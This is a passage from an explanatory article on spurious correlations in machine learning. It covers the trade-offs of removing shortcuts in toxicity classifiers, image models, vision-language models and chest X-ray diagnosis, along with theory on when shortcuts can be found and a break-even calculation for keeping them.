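In a second experiment, the models detected toxic comments, and the spurious features were words for social groups. Removing the words lowered overall accuracy from 90.1% to 89.0%. Among comments containing the word "gay", accuracy rose by 19 points for harmless comments and fell by 40 for toxic ones. Part of the overall drop may come from errors in the labels. Khani and Liang found that annotators had labelled some harmless statements about being gay as toxic, so a model that correctly classifies those statements as harmless is marked wrong.

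More data reduces the loss of accuracy in cases like these. In an experiment with pairs of handwritten digits, the gap between the models with and without the spurious feature shrank as the training set grew. Unlabelled data can also help. Khani and Liang had the model with the earrings entry label 50,000 more photographs, then trained a model without the entry on those labels and the original examples. The second model's accuracy was 83.2%, almost the same as the first's, and it did not depend on the entry.

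### Suppressing one shortcut and strengthening another

A model that loses one shortcut may rely more on another. When Khani and Liang removed hair colour from a model that also used earrings to predict whether someone was wearing lipstick, accuracy for people with earrings but no lipstick fell from 37.0% to 33.3%.

Li, Evtimov and colleagues built a dataset called UrbanCars to study this under controlled conditions in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training images, the background matches the type of car 95% of the time, as does an object next to the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The table gives accuracy on the usual mix of images and on images where the background, the object or both don't match the car.

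| Training method | Usual mix | Background wrong | Object wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Group-robust, background labelled | 96.0% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Group-robust, object labelled | 95.7% | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| Group-robust, both labelled | 91.6% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |
| Last-layer retraining, both labelled | 89.7% | 79.0% | 82.8% | 44.5% |

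Group-robust training with background labels made the model much better at ignoring the background but much worse when the object was misleading. This happened because the object matches the car 95% of the time even among images with the wrong background, so it remains an excellent cue.

Despite the whac-a-mole effect, all four label-based methods in the study improved accuracy in the worst case, where both cues were wrong, when only one shortcut was labelled. Whether partial removal is worthwhile therefore depends on which cues are likely to fail. A buyer who expects new objects in familiar streets should prefer the ordinary model to one trained to ignore the background.

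Labelling both shortcuts helps more but lowers accuracy by 6 points on the usual mix. The paper's own method avoids most of that loss. It trains a separate final layer on each kind of altered image, such as images with swapped backgrounds, and another layer that estimates which alteration a new image resembles. Accuracy was 96.7% on the usual mix and 90.8% when both cues were wrong. But the alterations changed exactly the cues that the test changed, so the result shows what is possible when every shortcut is already known.

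Such lists are seldom complete. In ImageNet, many training pictures of cartons carry a Chinese watermark, which affected nearly every model that Li and colleagues tested. Adding a watermark to all the test pictures cut the accuracy of a standard network, ResNet-50, from 76.1% to 49.4%. Training a network to rely less on texture seemed to strengthen the watermark's effect. Adding the watermark then improved carton recognition by 36 percentage points, up from 30. But ImageNet has only 50 test pictures of cartons, so the difference is three pictures.

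A model can also learn to discount obvious cues in general. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned two vision-language models on some of the misleading correlations in SpuriVerse, the collection of misleading pictures drawn from GPT-4o's errors, and tested them on others. Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved from 35.2% to 78.4% on the unfamiliar correlations, but its accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 81.2% to 67.2%. A Llama model improved from 41.6% to 80.0% on the unfamiliar correlations and fell from 73.4% to 56.8% on ordinary pictures. Mixing ordinary pictures into the training data recovered about half of the lost accuracy but reduced the improvement on unfamiliar correlations.

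The trade-off may be easier to avoid than it appears from these figures. The largest gains came from fine-tuning on artificial pictures that all contained the misleading cue, so training favored relying less on that cue everywhere. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on a smaller set of real pictures instead, accuracy on misleading pictures rose by 10 points and accuracy on ordinary ones did not fall.

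### When an algorithm has to find the shortcut

The methods above mostly rely on someone to name the shortcut. If nobody can, an algorithm has to find it by comparing environments. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) ask when this is possible in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* Their linear model uses d-dimensional data, in which k dimensions have the same relation to the outcome in every environment, while the spurious ones shift between environments by an amount γ.

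If the spurious relationships are identical in every training environment, no amount of data can identify the stable dimensions. Otherwise, the number of examples needed from each environment is proportional to

k(d − k) / (mγ²)

where m is the number of environments. Halving the difference between environments therefore quadruples the data requirement. The formula also assumes that the environments between them disturb every spurious direction. One condition that guarantees identification in most cases requires at least d − k + 1 environments, which is 17 if 4 of 20 dimensions are stable. Fewer can be enough when the shifts have a simpler structure.

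Even with enough data, the search may take too long. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 features out of 100. Zhou and colleagues construct cases in which trying every possibility would find the stable direction from a moderate amount of data, but any fast algorithm that found it would also solve a search problem they assume to be hard. They don't derive that assumption from a standard one. If it holds, no fast algorithm is guaranteed to find the stable direction in every case, but these are worst cases, so the result doesn't predict how hard the search will be on ordinary data.

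Zhou and colleagues also list four situations in which efficient methods can work:

- Only a few features make up the stable part.
- A matrix that contrasts the environments clearly separates stable from spurious directions.
- Each spurious feature's correlation with the outcome, or another simple statistic, visibly changes between environments.
- Stable and spurious features are uncorrelated within each environment.

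An analyst can check for the third by calculating each feature's correlation with the outcome in every environment and comparing the highest value with the lowest. If the correlations hardly vary, Zhou and colleagues advise collecting data from more varied environments before collecting more from similar ones.

### Features that only look spurious

Some features look like shortcuts because a model that relied on them alone would fail. Negation words are an example in MultiNLI, a standard language dataset in which a classifier decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Researchers often treat words like "not" as spurious because they are more common in contradictions. But "The dog is not asleep" contradicts "The dog is asleep", and without "not" the two sentences would be identical and the right answer would be "follows". "The dog is not barking"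 also contains "not", but it doesn't contradict "The dog is asleep".

A classifier needs negation words, but has to combine them with the rest of the sentence. Adding training pairs that contain a negation but no contradiction would weaken the misleading correlation between the two and keep the words available. Deleting the words would make many of the questions impossible to answer.

Analysts can make the same mistake with a variable that directly causes the outcome. *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (Blaas, Goliński and colleagues, 2024) discusses diagnosing a thickened heart muscle from an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. A high body mass index (BMI) can cause the condition and also changes the recording. Many published models leave out such background variables. If patients at a new hospital have higher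 BMIs, the same recording can correspond to a different probability of disease there, unless the model includes BMI. Training the network to ignore any trace of BMI in the recording doesn't solve this problem.

In one of their simulations, a background variable of this kind was present in 40% of the training population. The predictor that ignored the variable did worse than guessing once that share rose above 80%, while the predictor that used it stayed as accurate as possible throughout. They chose an extreme case, in which the same measurement predicted opposite outcomes in the two groups. In a milder case, including the variable made almost no difference.

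The advice reverses if the variable is associated with the disease only through a hidden common cause and that association may change, because including the variable can then make the predictor less robust than leaving it out. This case can look identical in the training data to one where the variable causes the disease, so someone has to know which case applies.

### Demographic shortcuts in chest X-rays

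Neural networks can infer a patient's age, sex and self-reported race from a chest X-ray, and may use them as shortcuts when predicting disease. Cropping the image isn't enough to remove this information. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) suggests that the signal for sex is spread across the image, at least for some networks.

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on X-rays from a Boston hospital. The models varied in their task, their settings and whether they used a method for removing demographic shortcuts. The researchers tested the models on a combined set of images from five other collections in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. They measured fairness mainly by the gap between groups in how often a model missed disease.

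With ordinary training, gaps between age groups reached 30 percentage points. Models whose internal representations encoded more about a patient's demographics tended to have larger gaps. For detecting an enlarged heart, the gap between patients aged 18 to 40 and those 80 or over was about 20 points. Group-robust and adversarial training could close that gap with almost no loss in how well the model ranked patients by risk.

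At the Boston hospital, then, removing the shortcut looked nearly harmless by that measure, but less so by others. Fairer models tended to differ more between groups in calibration, which is how well predicted risks match actual ones. For some tasks they also had lower average precision, which emphasises whether the patients a model flags really have the disease.

Equal error rates conflict with calibration when a disease is more common in one group than another. Suppose a disease affects 40% of older patients and 10% of younger ones, and a model catches 80% of cases and raises false alarms for 10% of healthy patients in both groups. A positive result then means an 84% chance of disease for an older patient but 47% for a younger one. A doctor who read both results the same way would overtreat the young or undertreat the old. To give each patient an accurate risk, the model must use age, and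 its error rates will then generally differ between the groups.

Models that ranked patients well in Boston also tended to do so at the other hospitals, but fairness often did not transfer. Yang and colleagues examined 16 combinations of disease and demographic attribute. In five of them, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more the relationship was positive but weak. The correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs and age, but −0.50 for a collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race.

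This can happen because moving a model to a new hospital can change its error rate more for some groups than for others. One model, trained in California to recognise healthy X-rays, wrongly cleared sick men and women about equally often. In Boston, that error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men. Closing a gap at the first hospital does not prevent this difference.

These results still support some forms of removal. Among models with adequate accuracy in Boston, those whose representations contained the least demographic information were fairer at new hospitals, on average, than those with the smallest gap in Boston. Adversarial training, which removes that information directly, gave the fairest results of the six training methods. A small gap at one hospital may come from errors that happen to cancel there, but a model that encodes little information about a patient's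 age can't rely on age much at any hospital. *Drop the shortcuts* reports that altering the training images also improved fairness and made race harder to detect.

Newer and more general models also have this problem. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compared such a model with radiologists on chest X-rays. The model's representations contained more demographic information than radiologists could infer, and it missed disease more often in women, younger patients and Black patients. Its gaps between groups were larger than the radiologists' on the same task, so the images probably don't fully explain them.

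Yang and colleagues don't recommend removing demographic information in every case. Sex is a direct cause of differences in breast cancer risk, so a model should rely on it as much as its real effect warrants. Race may stand in for poverty or access to care, and that relationship can vary by place and decade. They let whoever deploys the model decide whether to use race as a proxy for such causes. Forcing equal error rates can also produce equality by making predictions worse for everyone.

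### The break-even probability

Whether to accept the costs of removal depends on how likely the shortcut is to fail. In Li's two-signal model, with an invariant signal of 0.55, the invariant rule is right 77.5% of the time. The shortcut rule is right 90% of the time, or 35% if the shortcut's correlation flips from 0.80 to −0.30. Keeping the shortcut therefore gains 12.5 points of accuracy or loses 42.5. If p is the chance of a flip, keeping it pays when

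12.5(1 − p) > 42.5p

which means that p must be below 12.5/55, or about 23%.

This threshold is higher if removing the shortcut also damages the rest of the model. If accuracy without the shortcut is 74.5% instead of 77.5%, for example, keeping the shortcut is better up to a 28% chance of a flip. Monitoring raises the threshold much more. If outcomes come back quickly enough for someone to notice a flip and switch to the invariant rule after a tenth of the model's working life, the loss from a flip shrinks to 4.25 points and the threshold rises to 75%. If the model predicts a number, reducing the shortcut's weight may be better than either keeping or removing it.

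Unequal harms can lower the threshold just as sharply. The calculation so far counts all errors equally. But a shortcut in a screening programme might mostly prevent false alarms while it holds and mostly cause missed cases of disease after it flips. If each error it causes does k times as much harm as each error it prevents, the threshold becomes 12.5/(12.5 + 42.5k).

| Harm of an error caused, relative to one prevented (k) | Keep the shortcut if the chance of a flip is below | Past deployments without a flip needed to show this |
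|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 12 |
| 2 | 13% | 22 |
| 5 | 5.6% | 53 |
| 10 | 2.9% | 104 |

The last column gives the number of past deployments, all without a flip, needed to establish with 95% confidence that the chance of a flip is below the threshold. It assumes that those deployments were independent and a fair sample of future ones. A hospital group might well have a dozen comparable deployments, but hardly anyone has a hundred. A good track record alone will therefore rarely justify keeping the shortcut when missed diseases are ten times as bad as false alarms. The justification then has to come from knowing why the correlation exists.
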